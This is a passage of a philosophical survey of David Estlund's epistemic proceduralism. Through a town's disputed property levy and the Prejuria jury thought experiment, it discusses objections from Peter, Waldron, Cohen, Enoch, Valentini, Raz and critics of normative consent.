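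For example, suppose 100 proposals come before the town over some years. Justice permits 50 of them and requires 10 of those 50. The town passes 40. If its choices had nothing to do with justice, we would expect about 4 of the 10 required laws to pass and about 20 of the 40 passed laws to be permissible. If instead the town passes 6 of the required laws, and 26 of its 40 laws are permissible, it does better than random on both measures.

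In this town, 14 of the 40 laws passed would still be unjust. On a correctness theory those 14 would be illegitimate, and the residents would disagree about which ones they were. On Estlund's view the town may enforce all 40, except any that are gravely unjust. Estlund says his theory gets more legitimacy from a given amount of epistemic value, so it needs only a modest amount. His claim about the vote is therefore easier to accept than the claim that majorities are nearly always right. Whether it is easy enough to accept depends on how much reasonable people disagree about procedures as well as laws.

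The conception of justice must be acceptable too, though the reason is less obvious. Estlund argues that if people each tried to apply the whole truth about justice as they saw it, they would spend their time on different religious and philosophical questions and could hardly think together about the case at hand. He therefore supposes that citizens share, at least roughly, a public conception of justice, which they can use for practical purposes while disagreeing about the truth.

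An example Estlund uses for a related point shows what this might be like. The police conduct an illegal search and find a cash machine receipt that places a defendant near the scene of a crime. The judge excludes it, and both sides agree to proceed as if the defendant had been far away. The prosecutor knows that this is false, but he can accept it as the right assumption for the trial.

The shared conception also limits what a majority vote can justify. Suppose the town votes for compulsory Bible study because most residents believe Christianity is true. It would be strange if the vote could justify this law when the truth of Christianity could not. Estlund could reply that the vote has epistemic value for questions that residents answer using a shared conception of justice, and that this majority was answering a different question.

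Estlund says only that a shared conception of justice is probably necessary, and that without one his argument would have to proceed with citizens addressing true justice. There may well be no shared conception. Rawls, whose later work treats several conceptions of justice as reasonable, did not expect citizens to converge on one. If the 800 and the majority judge taxes by different conceptions, the town may do better than random by one conception and worse by the other. The 800 would then have a qualified reason to doubt the procedure as well as the levy.

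### Peter's alternative

Peter thinks legitimacy should not depend on finding right answers at all. On her view, which she calls *pure epistemic proceduralism*, a democratic decision is legitimate if it results from a process that is politically and epistemically fair. She takes her examples of epistemic fairness from the philosopher of science Helen Longino. There should be public forums for criticism, and people on both sides should respond to the criticism they receive. They should have publicly recognised standards to appeal to, and nobody should gain intellectual authority from wealth or social position.

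Peter objects that because Estlund judges procedures by how well they find the correct answer, he tends to treat continuing disagreement as a conflict between a correct view and a mistaken one, and so misses the value of dissent. By complaining, the 800 may teach the town what it is like to own an expensive house on a small income, even if they are wrong about the levy.

On the coin toss, Peter replies that deliberation, besides selecting an outcome, shapes what people want and what is on the agenda, which a coin cannot do. She grants a weaker form of Estlund's objection, namely that theories appealing only to fairness do not make clear what people learn by deliberating.

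Peter's reply is not enough to show why the town should vote. In 1997 Estlund had already imagined tossing a coin after deliberation to choose among the options that still have some support. The town could hold its meetings, learn what it could and then toss the coin. If this still seems a poor basis for forcing people to pay, learning alone does not explain why a vote is a better one. Peter could say that few people would argue carefully for two months if a coin were going to decide. But then the vote would be valuable as an incentive to debate, which is a weak reason to enforce its result.

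Estlund has also questioned whether a process can be rational without reference to any independent standard. If it picks out the better reasons, they are presumably better by some standard that the process did not create. In 1997 he concluded that a process could not be rational in this way, but his book is more cautious. It describes a school committee planning a prom, whose members might come to understand the reasons for each option much better without making better choices. That would be worth something, but he doubts it would be worth enough to explain why we care about democracy in making laws. Peter avoids the original problem by following Longino, who holds that what counts as knowledge depends on the process of criticism itself.

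The 800 have to accept less on her account than on Estlund's, since they need not believe that votes tend to be right. But they must accept that a well-conducted process is enough to make its result binding, and the coin toss gives them some reason to doubt that. Her account also makes it harder to explain what the 800 mean when they say that the town got the levy wrong. Estlund needs only a thin notion of truth, on which it is true that gender discrimination is unjust if gender discrimination is unjust. Few of the 800 would deny that it is true in this sense that some taxes are unjust. They are more likely to doubt that a vote among their neighbours picks the just taxes more often than chance would.

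## Whether people disagree about procedures as much as about laws

Some residents object to the town's procedure because they doubt that votes identify just taxes. Others think that only those who pay a tax should vote on it, that a tax should need a two-thirds majority, or that judges should make the final decision. If a qualified resident can reject what Estlund claims about the vote, the requirement that defeated the case for the levy on its merits also defeats the case based on the vote.

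Holding another vote would not settle a disagreement about the voting rule. Suppose residents disagree about whether a simple majority is enough to pass a new tax, and the council offers to settle this by simple majority. Those who want two-thirds will object to that vote for the same reason, and any third procedure for choosing between the two rules can meet the same objection. This regress can arise even if people disagree about procedures less often than about laws, because a single qualified objection to each procedure is enough to defeat its justification.

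### Estlund's case against Waldron

Estlund pressed a version of this objection against someone else before he had to answer it himself. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, discussed Waldron's book *Law and Disagreement*. Waldron holds that reasonable people disagree even about justice and rights, so nobody may rely on a contested view of them to limit what majorities decide, for example by letting a court strike down laws. Estlund found three claims in the book that cannot all be true:

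1. Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis beyond reasonable objection.
2. No position about what justice, fairness or legitimacy requires is beyond reasonable disagreement.
3. Political decisions have authority when a fair majority process, with proper deliberation, produced them.

The third claim is itself a position about legitimacy. The second claim implies that people can reasonably reject it, and the first implies that it then cannot support any power. The first two claims together lead to philosophical anarchism, the view that no state is legitimate. Waldron does not state either claim in this form, but Estlund argues that he relies on both.

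Waldron replied at a conference in 1999 by limiting the first claim to the duty to obey, which would let the state enforce majority decisions even on people who reasonably reject majority rule. Estlund answered that if the state may coerce people on grounds they reasonably reject, it has no reason to hold the vote and may as well enforce the best laws directly.

He suggested giving up the second claim. He considered dismissing only objections that are crazy or vicious, but every account of legitimacy has opponents who are neither. Anyone who accepts the first claim and thinks that some state is legitimate must therefore count some sane and decent objections as unreasonable. On this view, procedures and laws differ morally in which objections count. A survey could not reveal this difference, because people disagree about everything.

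This argument works backwards from the existence of legitimate states. If there are any, some procedure must be beyond reasonable objection, but that procedure need not be majority voting. The argument also fits badly with Estlund's later rule against defining who counts as qualified so as to guarantee that some justification passes. A resident who wants a two-thirds rule for taxes could fairly ask why her objection, though decent, should be set aside.

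Estlund also gave a reason to expect more agreement about procedures. People can have grounds for trusting a method without knowing or agreeing on the answers it should give. Scientists routinely trust methods this way, since they seldom have independent access to the truth to check the results against. Similarly, citizens with different conceptions of justice might all accept that open debate and voting tend to find whatever justice requires. Estlund's argument would then depend less on a shared conception of justice.

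Waldron objects that people who disagree about morality also disagree about how to find moral truth. The comparison with science does not fully answer him. Estlund notes that researchers can infer a method's reliability on a new question from its success on others, but they must already agree on the answers to some questions. The town might agree on a few, such as whether past votes kept slavery illegal or let everyone speak. Success on those would be weak evidence that voting is reliable on whether house values are a fair basis for a tax.

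Thomas Christiano defends democracy on the basis of a particular account of justice. Such a view can stop the regress because it isn't neutral. On this view, someone who rejects equal voting is mistaken about justice, so no further procedure has to settle the disagreement. But Estlund can't take this route without changing his theory, because he holds that a claim's truth isn't enough to make it available as a premise.

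### Cohen on procedures with substance built in

Another way to deny the difference is to argue that agreement on procedures already includes agreement on substance. The philosopher Joshua Cohen argued this in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), responding to Stuart Hampshire, who thought that people with conflicting moralities could agree on fair procedures for settling disputes but not on what else justice requires. On Hampshire's view, people can reasonably insist on being heard but not on winning.

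Cohen imagines a religiously divided society in which everyone accepts democratic procedures. A constitutional amendment then requires everyone to worship on Sunday, but a minority believe that God has commanded them to worship on a different day. They can still vote and campaign for repeal, so the democratic process is intact. Cohen asks how they could have consented to a procedure that might realistically produce this result.

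A defender of pure procedure might reply that a fair procedure for such a society would require more than a simple majority on religious matters. Cohen thinks this defender concedes his point by judging the procedure on how well it protects an interest in religious practice. People who agree on that procedure are agreeing that this interest matters. Similarly, he thinks anyone who accepts that all adults should have access to political decisions cannot consistently argue in the political process that some people's interests count for less.

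Cohen concludes only that if moral diversity is compatible with agreement on democratic procedures, it is also compatible with agreement on a good deal of substantive justice. He points out that a nihilist could accept this and conclude that moral diversity rules out agreement on either. His argument therefore does not answer the regress and can even strengthen it, because people have more to reject in a procedure with more substantive content.

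Cohen's argument weakens Estlund's position less than Hampshire's. Estlund already denies that a vote can justify enforcing gravely unjust laws, and he doesn't claim that every substantive principle is open to qualified objection. The agreement Cohen hopes for also wouldn't settle most tax disputes. It might include Rawls's principle that economic inequalities should work to the greatest advantage of the worst off, but the town's residents could all accept that and still disagree about whether a levy on house values, spent on a school, satisfies it. Cohen's argument suggests that the contrast between general commitments and their detailed application is more important than the one between procedures and laws, since many of the rules of a voting system are detailed applications too.

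### The extra burden on unequal rule

Estlund takes up the objection in the second chapter of *Democratic Authority*, while arguing against *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Qualified people can doubt that any proposed rulers are wiser than the rest, as with the committee of three wise residents, so no justification can rely on the claim that they are wiser. Estlund calls this principle "no invidious comparisons".

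Someone with a qualified point of view can also doubt that majority rule is the best way to decide, so Estlund seems to have exempted equal voting from a test he applies to its rivals.

Estlund answers that he has not. The majority rules the minority in each decision, and this needs a justification that every qualified point of view can accept. Unequal voting needs a second justification, because it also formally and permanently subjects some people to the rule of others. If nobody can supply the second, then by default this further rule does not exist. He adds that none of this assumes democracy is valuable. The acceptability requirement does not mention voting, and it leaves open whether an undemocratic arrangement could meet it.

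Suppose the town gave two votes to every university graduate. The winners of the levy vote would still rule the losers, as they do now. But a resident without a degree would also rank below the graduates in every future vote, whatever her opinion. If nothing justifies that ranking, the town must drop it, leaving each resident with one vote.

Yuval Eylon objected that a stable majority that always wins is as troubling as formal rule by a minority. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, replied that graduates with extra votes are a group singled out in advance, who may well vote on both sides of a question, whereas a majority is just the people who voted the same way, each with one vote. A resident can ask of the graduates, "why them and not me?" That question doesn't apply to a majority, since the rule did not single anyone out. Estlund thinks this holds even if the extra votes are temporary,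 although factions that took turns having them might end up as equals over time.

He accepts that always losing is frustrating, but he does not think it is a moral problem in itself. If the town's poorer homeowners lost every vote on taxes, the moral question would be whether the taxes were unjust to them. This is hard to accept for people who have no prospect of winning, but it follows from his view that a procedure's value lies in its results.

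The reply works against extra votes for graduates, but it doesn't show that majority rule is acceptable, because many other procedures also treat everyone equally. Under a two-thirds rule everyone has an equal vote, yet the levy would have failed, since only 60 per cent supported it. The town could also draw one ballot at random and adopt the choice marked on it.

According to Estlund's 2000 article, Waldron prefers majority rule to such a lottery because it gives each person a greater chance of determining the outcome. Waldron is right that the chance is greater. Among 2,001 voters, if everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, one voter has about a 1 in 56 chance of breaking a tie, compared with a 1 in 2,001 chance of having her ballot drawn. Estlund asks why being decisive should matter, and notes that if it did, we should prefer very small assemblies.

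To choose among the equal procedures, Estlund has to return to epistemic value. He must claim that majority voting after open debate tends to produce better decisions than a lottery, and decisions not clearly worse than those of a two-thirds rule. A qualified sceptic may doubt these claims. Eylon argued that the suspicion of hidden bias, which Estlund raises against educated voters, applies to majorities too, and Estlund granted that it would be troubling if persistent majorities were commonly biased. If the claims fail, the default is that nobody may rule, so the residents would have no legitimate way to decide.

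Estlund says that meeting this burden is the task of the whole book, so this chapter is not a complete defence. It establishes only that any doubts about equal voting also apply to unequal voting, which faces one further doubt.

### Enoch and the choice of cases

David Enoch questioned the requirement of general acceptability itself in *On Estlund's "Democratic Authority"* (2009). As Estlund reports the criticism, Enoch thought that Estlund's book gives little positive argument for the requirement and that its rulings about who counts as qualified are ad hoc. This criticism is separate from the regress objection but affects the answer to it, because if Estlund may decide case by case which objections count, he can dismiss those that threaten majority rule and keep those that threaten its rivals.

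On the first point, Estlund replied that he does offer some positive support, by presenting the requirement as an extension of religious toleration. He thought it would be odd for some people to command others whose beliefs are conscientious and reasonable without being able to offer a justification those beliefs allow them to accept. He admitted that he mostly defends the requirement against objections, but said that every argument has to start somewhere and that Enoch had not explained what was wrong with this starting point.

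On the second point, Estlund compared his method with Enoch's. Enoch favours judging institutions by their consequences, and suggested that subjecting atheists to Catholic doctrine would be a bad consequence. Enoch can say this without a general theory of what is good. Likewise, Estlund thinks people can discuss whether a particular objection is qualified without a general theory of qualification, though he would like to have one.

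That is a fair defence of reasoning from cases, and it works well when people agree about the cases. Few would say that a wish to be king should block a constitution. But the parties dispute whether a qualified person may reject simple majority rule for taxes, and a general theory would be most useful in disputed cases like this.

### Thin and deep disagreement

In *Justice and Democracy*, Valentini (2010) distinguishes thin from deep disagreement about justice. In a *thin* disagreement, citizens disagree about what justice requires but agree about what would make a claim about it true. She compares this to two people arguing over whether a friend has flu or glandular fever. Both know that the answer depends on which virus is in his blood, so they can agree that a doctor is better placed to say. In a *deep* disagreement, people also disagree about what would make a claim of justice true.

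Valentini argues that when reasonable disagreement is thin, democracy is valuable only as a means, if at all, because citizens could recognise and consult experts. When disagreement is deep, justice also requires democracy for its own sake. She thinks real political disagreements are commonly deep. She would still limit democracy by having a constitution protect basic liberties and subsistence, but she places the proper extent of redistributive taxation outside the constitution's scope.

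Some of the dispute about the levy may be thin. If everyone agrees that a tax is just when it follows people's ability to pay, they can ask an economist how closely house values track income. Others may believe that justice requires leaving people with whatever they earn in a free market, or doing whatever most helps the worst off. An economist can't tell them which test is right, and on Valentini's account an equal vote matters most in disputes like this.

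Her account bases democracy on equal respect, so it does not rely on the vote's accuracy. But it depends on her assumption that justice requires equal respect, and that this means arrangements must be justifiable to the people who live under them. She says that she will not defend this assumption there. A resident who accepts equal respect could think that it requires a two-thirds rule or a court. The distinction is more useful for deciding which questions need a vote than for deciding which voting rule to use.

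### A dispute about a court

Suppose some homeowners challenge the levy in a constitutional court, arguing that it violates a guarantee of equal treatment. Ruth and Daniel both voted against the levy. Ruth thinks the court is entitled to strike it down, because majorities are poor judges of their own unfairness. Daniel thinks judges should not have that power, and that he should try to win the next vote. Both are well informed and willing to justify themselves to others, so there is no obvious reason to disqualify either.

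Daniel has some support from Estlund, who wrote in 2000 that people might reasonably doubt whether a reviewing court would apply the right standard better than a majority would. Daniel can also ask of the judges, "why them and not me?" Ruth could answer that councillors also have powers other residents lack, and that nobody thinks this makes representative government illegitimate. The judges may hold office under rules that equal voters made. Daniel would have to explain why a court is different, perhaps because voters cannot remove its members.

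Ruth could also argue that when qualified people cannot agree, the town should default to whatever involves less power. If the levy stands, the town may use force to collect it, whereas if the court strikes it down, nobody has to pay it or risk prison for refusing. Daniel would reply that striking down a law is an exercise of power by a few judges over 1,200 voters.

Lister anticipated this sort of difficulty, arguing that qualified people may disagree about which option counts as the state doing nothing. His example is a law against domestic assault in a state that already punishes assault in public. The new law forbids something that used to be legal, but it also stops the state from treating someone who defends a beaten spouse as an attacker, so it is unclear whether the state now exercises more power or less.

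Lister also asks whether the requirement should apply to whole constitutions or to each power separately. Ruth and Daniel would presumably both prefer either arrangement to having no state, so either could pass as a whole constitution. If each power is tested separately, Daniel's objection may defeat the court and Ruth's may defeat unreviewed taxation. Qualified people can also disagree about which test to use.

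Estlund's best answer is that a procedure only has to be better than chance and close to the best that people could defend to everyone. Ruth can think that a town decides less well without a court, and Daniel that it decides less well with one, while both accept that either arrangement meets this standard. Each could then accept the other's arrangement as binding where it exists. This makes agreement about procedures easier to reach than their preferences suggest, provided that neither thinks the other's arrangement is much worse than their own.

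It does not settle which arrangement a town should adopt when the town has yet to choose one. If Daniel proposes that the residents decide by a majority vote with no appeal, Ruth can point out that he is using his preferred procedure to choose between his procedure and hers.

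## Why a mistaken verdict can bind: the jury argument

The merits of a procedure are a good reason to adopt it, but the 800 can ask why those merits should still matter when the procedure has produced an unjust levy. In Estlund's theory, as Cerovac (2021) describes it in *Re-Reading Estlund*, citizens have substantive reasons to endorse a procedure and procedural reasons to accept its laws. This does not explain why the procedural reasons should still hold when the procedure makes a mistake. Estlund looks for the explanation in criminal trials, where many people already think they do. If a jury acquits a man whose neighbours know he is guilty, few people would say the neighbours may lock him up themselves.

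### Prejuria

Existing juries get their powers from the law, so Estlund imagines a community, Prejuria, that has no legal system. Its people agree that theft, assault and fraud are wrong, and well-known social rules set a punishment for each crime. But nobody has the job of accusing, trying or punishing anyone. Estlund tells the story in three versions.

In one version, people rely on private judgment. Prudence Powers owns a general store, and at least a dozen people claim to have seen her sneaking out the back of a rival's store just before it burned down. A year later, nobody will talk to her or do business with her, and nobody steps in when people attack her in the street. She stays at home and lives on what she can make herself. This happens to be roughly equivalent to the long imprisonment that the rules prescribe, but some of the rougher residents may also kill her.

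In another version, the church fathers meet on Friday nights and announce on Saturday mornings what should happen to whom. They have announced that Powers should stay confined to her home for nineteen years.

In the last version, a private group called Citizens for Public Justice picks six residents at random to hear the case for and against each accused person and decide whether to impose the punishment. No law authorises the group, and the residents have not promised to obey its juries.

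The jury system is clearly preferable, but a system can be good without anyone having a duty to obey it. Estlund argues that residents do have a duty to obey the juries, partly because of how the three arrangements compare. In his view, no qualified person could deny that juries will do better than private judgment or random verdicts. The church fathers might do better still, but they are all adult men of one religion, and a qualified resident could doubt that they would be more accurate than her neighbours. She would do nothing wrong by refusing to accept their authority.

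Many countries leave criminal trials largely to professional judges, and reasonable people disagree about whether judges or juries are more accurate. The argument does not depend on the answer, because a jury's verdict, like the result of a vote, can bind even if another procedure would be more accurate.

### The antivigilante principle

John Locke argued that if everyone may punish wrongdoers, the resulting chaos is bad for everyone. Estlund takes the *antivigilante principle* from this argument: when a system serves the purposes of judgment and punishment without private punishment, private punishment is morally wrong. Suppose a jury in Prejuria acquits Powers of starting a fire, but one of her neighbours saw her light it. He knows the jury was mistaken and is right to reject its verdict, but the verdict still binds him, so he may not punish her.

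The principle makes a difference only if private punishment would otherwise be permissible. Estlund thinks mild kinds would be. In a village without courts, people could forcibly keep a known thief out of taverns, shops and meetings. Once an adequate public system has acquitted him, they may still avoid his company, but they may not shut him out by force.

A sceptic might say that the juries are not exercising authority, since they never order anyone to refrain from private punishment. People often create duties for others without having authority over them. A pedestrian who steps into the road, for example, gives drivers a duty to slow down. Estlund replies that creating the duty is sometimes the point of the act, even though nobody issues a command. Someone who pins an advertisement to a public noticeboard makes it wrong for others to cover it, and someone who wears a wedding ring forbids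 others to ask her on a date. Stopping private punishment is likewise a main purpose of public trials. Estlund admits that he cannot say precisely where the line falls between these cases and ones like the pedestrian's.

Mistaken convictions are a harder case than mistaken acquittals. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund leaves open whether a jailer must go on holding someone he knows to be innocent. He observes that secretly freeing an innocent prisoner seems less bad than punishing someone whom a jury has acquitted. He also considers the idea that public punishment exists mainly to remove any excuse for private punishment. In his short overview of the book, he goes further and says that a duly appointed jailer has a moral duty, at least within limits, not to free a convicted defendant.

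A mistaken acquittal requires third parties to hold back, whereas a mistaken conviction, like an unjust tax, puts a burden on someone who should not have to bear it. The antivigilante principle is therefore most convincing for mistaken acquittals, the cases that least resemble the levy.

### From a shared task to a duty to obey

The antivigilante principle is a reason to believe that juries have authority, but it does not explain where the authority comes from. Estlund's explanation can be set out in five steps:

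1. The lack of any common system of judgment and punishment is a humanitarian disaster, as mass poverty is, and everyone has a duty to do a fair share towards ending it.
2. No qualified point of view can deny that the jury system has a decent tendency to reach accurate verdicts.
3. It is important that people commit themselves to obeying such a system, so anyone whom the system asked for a commitment would have a duty to give it.
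4. Refusing would be wrong, and a wrongful refusal of this kind has no moral effect.
5. So the residents are under the juries' authority just as if they had agreed to it.

A *fair share* is a contribution that would solve or greatly reduce the problem if everyone contributed similarly. Without the second step, anyone who took charge could demand obedience. Estlund does not think people would have to obey courts run by the Hell's Angels motorcycle club, however badly they needed courts.

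The first step faces an objection that the philosopher A. John Simmons has raised against theories of this kind. If the need for justice makes demands on everyone in the world, it is unclear why Prejurians should obey Prejuria's juries in particular. Estlund answers that dividing the work by district may be the best way to meet a worldwide need. Suppose the charity Oxfam opened offices around the world, and each office told local people how much to give. If the scheme worked reasonably well, a person's duty would plausibly be to follow her own office's instructions rather than weigh the demands of every office.

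The third step distinguishes obeying from promising to obey. Obedience ends the disorder, and a promise does nothing if nobody keeps it. But Estlund thinks a commitment can have value apart from making the act more likely. Parents who help their daughter pay for college might reasonably want her promise to repay them, even if a tax incentive would make repayment just as likely. Doctors swear an oath to serve their patients, although heavier penalties for malpractice might influence their conduct as much.

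He needs the promise partly because he grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can come under another person's authority without some connection to her own will. The promise also explains why people must obey rather than help in some other way. Without it, a resident could guard a few neighbours, say she had done her share for public safety, and ignore the juries.

The promise also makes mistaken verdicts binding, because a promise to obey only the verdicts one agrees with would leave everyone relying on private judgment.

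The fourth and fifth steps rely on *normative consent*, which exists when a person would have been wrong to refuse consent to an authority. In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse. If authority required actual consent, he could escape hers by refusing anyway, and his bad behaviour would free him from a duty. Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that Joe is under her authority whether or not he agrees.

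Her authority also covers some mistakes. Suppose she orders Joe to fetch bandages when he correctly believes that securing drinking water first would be wiser. Unless the stakes are especially high, he should fetch the bandages. If his duty lapsed whenever she was wrong, he would follow her lead only when it was good, and she would have no authority. Estlund's later essay *Normative Consent and Authority* adds that authority is normally limited in scope.

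### Objections to normative consent

Refusals are often binding even when they are wrong. Suppose a man has borrowed his friend's car several times and then, for no good reason, refuses to lend her his own. He is behaving badly, but she still may not take his car. A refusal of sexual contact is also binding, even if it breaks a promise. Estlund replies that treating these refusals as void would permit someone to interfere with another's body or property, whereas treating a refusal of authority as void only creates a duty to obey. He also gives a case in which a wrongful refusal is void, where a flatmate never lets the other play music, but says he has no general criterion for telling the two kinds of case apart.

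On this reply, normative consent can show that the 800 ought to pay the levy, but the town must rely on the separate argument based on the vote to justify forcing them to pay.

Another objection is that the 800 have not wrongly refused consent, because nobody ever asked them for it. Estlund answers by comparing two situations that differ only in whether the authority asks a woman called Jodi for her consent. If asked, she would be bound whatever she said. It is hard to see why she should be free merely because nobody asked her, when her answer would have made no difference.

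Hagemeier (2022) argues that even if a wrongful refusal is void, and so cannot block authority, it does not count as consent, just as a spoiled ballot against the levy does not count as a vote for it. Estlund argues by symmetry that because we treat someone whose consent is void, perhaps because she gave it under threat, as if she had validly refused, we should treat someone whose refusal is void as if she had validly consented. But the two cases may not be symmetrical. Voiding consent returns people to the default position, which Estlund himself takes to be the absence of authority. Voiding a refusal would seem to return them to the same position, so something else would have to establish the authority.

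The obvious source of the duty to obey is whatever made the refusal to consent wrong. In Joe's case, that is the urgency of the rescue and the flight attendant's training. If these facts can create a duty to consent, perhaps they can also create a duty to obey without consent. Hagemeier calls a version of this argument the bypass objection and thinks it would defeat normative consent even if a void refusal did count as consent.

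Estlund replies that being wrong to refuse a new authority is different from already being under one. A passenger who won't agree to follow the driver's reasonable requests about caring for the car may be rude enough to be acting wrongly, even if the driver had no authority before he asked. Estlund grants that facts which create a duty to consent might always create a duty to obey too, but says his critics have to explain why they would. This shifts the burden of proof without showing that consent helps explain the duty to obey.

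Edmundson (2011) objects that consent has distinctive virtues in everyday dealings, and that theories of this kind cannot claim enough of them to justify political obligation. In his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) concedes that several central elements of his theory have little positive argument behind them. He defends what he calls the provisional leap, which means adopting an assumption to see where it leads when it would benefit the theory and there is no strong reason to reject it. Darwin did this when he lacked good evidence for any particular mechanism of inheritance. Estlund adds that a theory's promise is not evidence that its assumptions are true.

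Someone who rejects normative consent could keep the first two steps and say that the need for courts directly creates a duty to support a credible system of trials. A mistaken verdict could still bind, because the duty would be to support the system and not just its correct verdicts. But this view would make it harder to explain why a resident must obey when she could contribute in some other way.

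### Sensitivity and discrimination

On this argument, juries have authority partly because they tend to be right. Estlund points out that tending to be right can mean two things, as it can for a medical test. A procedure is *sensitive* if it is likely to give an answer when that answer is right, so it produces few false negatives. It is *discriminating* if an answer is likely to be right when the procedure gives it, so it produces few false positives.

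Suppose 60 of 100 people on trial in Prejuria are guilty. The juries convict 50 people, of whom 45 are guilty. Their sensitivity is 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent, and their discrimination is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. If they had convicted 50 people at random, we would expect 30 to be guilty, which gives a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a discrimination of 60 per cent. The juries are therefore better than random on both measures.

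Neither figure is very informative without the random benchmark. A jury that convicted everyone would have perfect sensitivity, but only because it never acquitted anyone. The whole system also matters, not only the trials that take place. A court that never tried anyone would be like the legislature that never passes a law. It would never convict an innocent person, but it would miss every guilty one.

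For laws, Estlund uses the two measures applied earlier to the town's 100 proposals: sensitivity to what justice requires and discrimination with regard to what justice permits. For juries, if one measure is better than random, the other must be too, because both concern guilt. But the measures for laws concern different things, so a town might pass most of the laws that justice requires and still do worse than a coin toss at avoiding unjust ones. To avoid weighing one result against the other, Estlund counts a system as better than random if it beats chance on at least one measure and does no worse than chance on either.

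Now suppose that the town has passed 100 laws. Justice permits 70 of them, 25 are mistaken but tolerable, and 5 are so unjust that no procedure could make them binding. The number of legitimate laws depends on the theory:

| | Correct (70) | Mistaken but tolerable (25) | Intolerable (5) | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness theory** | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| **Epistemic proceduralism, if the procedure qualifies** | 70 | 25 | 0 | up to 95 |
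| **Epistemic proceduralism, if it does no better than chance** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 95 is a maximum because legitimacy may have further conditions. The last row shows that epistemic proceduralism is not always the more generous theory. If the procedure fails the test, even the 70 just laws lose the legitimacy that comes from the procedure. A 70 per cent success rate is not enough by itself to pass the test. If justice permitted 70 per cent of the proposals before the town, choosing at random would have done as well at telling just proposals from unjust ones, and the town would have to show that it was better than chance at passing the laws that justice requires.

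Under the correctness theory, each resident and official would also have to decide which 70 laws were legitimate. Estlund notes that, for verdicts, this would mean jailers and police officers should ignore the court and rely on their own opinion of the defendant's guilt. They would then be using private judgment, as people do in the first version of Prejuria.

### Raz and the arbitrator

Joseph Raz gave another explanation of how mistaken decisions can bind, most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, they expect him to weigh the reasons that already apply to them, and they are to act on his award instead of their own view of those reasons. On Raz's *service conception*, authorities exist to help people act on the reasons they already have. A person normally has authority over others if they are likely to act on those reasons better by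 following his directives than by relying on their own judgment. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, summarises the condition this way: authority is justified only insofar as it decides better than its subjects what right reason requires.

Suppose that two traders have 100 disputes, and that the arbitrator decides 80 of them correctly while each trader, left to herself, would judge 60 correctly. A trader who follows every award will act correctly 80 times. If she follows only the awards she agrees with, she will do what she would have done anyway and act correctly 60 times. To benefit from the arbitrator's judgment, she has to follow him even when she thinks he is wrong, including when he is. The 20 mistaken awards bind her because following every award serves her better than relying on her own judgment.

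Estlund borrows from Raz the idea of authority as a moral power to require action, but not Raz's account of its basis. The two accounts differ about the resident in the earlier example, who is right about taxes 90 per cent of the time when the vote is right 80 per cent of the time. She would make more mistakes by following the vote, so on Raz's test it has no authority over her on those questions, unless the town's need for a common decision gives her a separate reason to follow it. On Estlund's account, the vote binds her as much as anyone else, because everyone can accept that it does better than chance, but not everyone can accept that she is wiser than her neighbours.

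They also differ about the church fathers. If the fathers were better than other residents at judging guilt, they could pass Raz's test even if many reasonable people doubted it, and in principle so could a reliable enough AI arbitrator. Raz later added a condition that excludes matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, which might rule out some such authorities. Estlund holds that someone who knows better still has to answer the question "what makes you boss?", and he rules out the church fathers because qualified people can doubt their reliability.

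Raz's account is about how reliable an authority actually is, while Estlund's is about reliability that all qualified people can accept. This creates a difficulty for Estlund, because he measures the vote by a shared conception of justice, and a procedure that does well by that conception could do terribly by the true one. He admits that if the gap were severe enough, there might be sufficient moral reason to set the shared conception aside.

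### From juries to elections

Estlund argues that democracy resembles the jury system in the ways that matter. No qualified person can deny the great value of just laws. Unlike the church fathers, elections do not favour any section of the population. Many citizens think together, which should help them to do better than chance. If this is right, and if there is no undemocratic arrangement that all qualified people judge to be better, the 800 would have been wrong to refuse to accept the town's procedure. They would then have a duty to pay the levy, although nobody asked for their consent.

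But trials have safeguards that elections lack. When Estlund explains why trials are fairly reliable, he mentions evidence, testimony, cross-examination, equality between the two sides and collective deliberation. Jurors must hear the whole case, and a judge can keep misleading evidence from them. In most elections, voters need not hear either side, and nobody cross-examines a candidate under oath. A court would normally dismiss a juror who stood to gain or lose money from the verdict, whereas most of the town's voters would either pay the levy or benefit from the school.

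The town held two months of meetings, but many of its voters may not have gone to any. If the six jurors in Prejuria had never met, had relied on rumours about the fire, and had included the rival whose store had burned down, it would be much less clear that a neighbour who knew the truth had to respect their verdict.

Estlund uses juries to show that a mistaken verdict can bind, not that elections are accurate. He expects political decisions to be much less reliable than trials, but thinks a moderately reliable system could still have authority if it were the best available. This answers the complaint that elections are worse than trials, but the 800 could still say that the town's vote was worse than it needed to be. The town could have sent every household a balanced account of the arguments, or asked a random panel of residents to question the council's experts.

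Voters' selfishness and ignorance are a more serious problem. Estlund grants that a democracy made up mostly of selfish, uninformed voters would lack the epistemic value on which its authority depends, just as a jury system would if the jurors made little effort. He adds that people can decide better than their answers to factual questions suggest. Parents, for example, do poorly on pollsters' questions about raising healthy, educated children, but it does not follow that they make bad decisions for their own. This is a reason not to dismiss voters, though it does not show that they do better than chance.

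Estlund proposes estimating how well democracies perform from how well they avoid six disasters that are worth avoiding on any reasonable view: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemics and genocide. If democracies are far better than random at avoiding these, he thinks it is reasonable to suppose that their decisions in general are better than random, when more important decisions are given more weight. He does not try to show that democracies are this good at avoiding disasters, because that would require detailed evidence about institutions. Even if they are, a good record on famine is weak evidence that a town will choose a fair tax.

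Voters also face a harder question than jurors do. In Prejuria, everyone agreed that arson was wrong and on how to punish it, so the jury only had to find out whether Powers had started the fire. Disagreement about the levy can be deep in Valentini's sense, because the residents may not agree on what would make a tax just. Perhaps no qualified person can deny that six people who listen to witnesses will do better than chance at finding out who started a fire, but it is much easier to doubt that voters will do better than chance at identifying a just tax.

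## Agreeing once to a rule for making decisions

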